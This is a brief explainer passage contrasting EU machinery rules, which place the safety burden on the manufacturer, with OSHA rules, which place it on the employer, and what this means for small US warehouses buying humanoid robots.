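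The EU Regulation makes the manufacturer show that a machine is safe before selling it, while OSHA's rules apply to the employer who uses it. An American warehouse that buys a humanoid robot therefore has to judge its fall risk, stopping distance and permitted loads itself, or pay someone who can. Large companies employ safety engineers for this, but a small one may depend on the seller's information and would benefit from asking for the worst-case stopping time and for test results with the objects it plans to handle. Some states run their own safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's and may be stricter.
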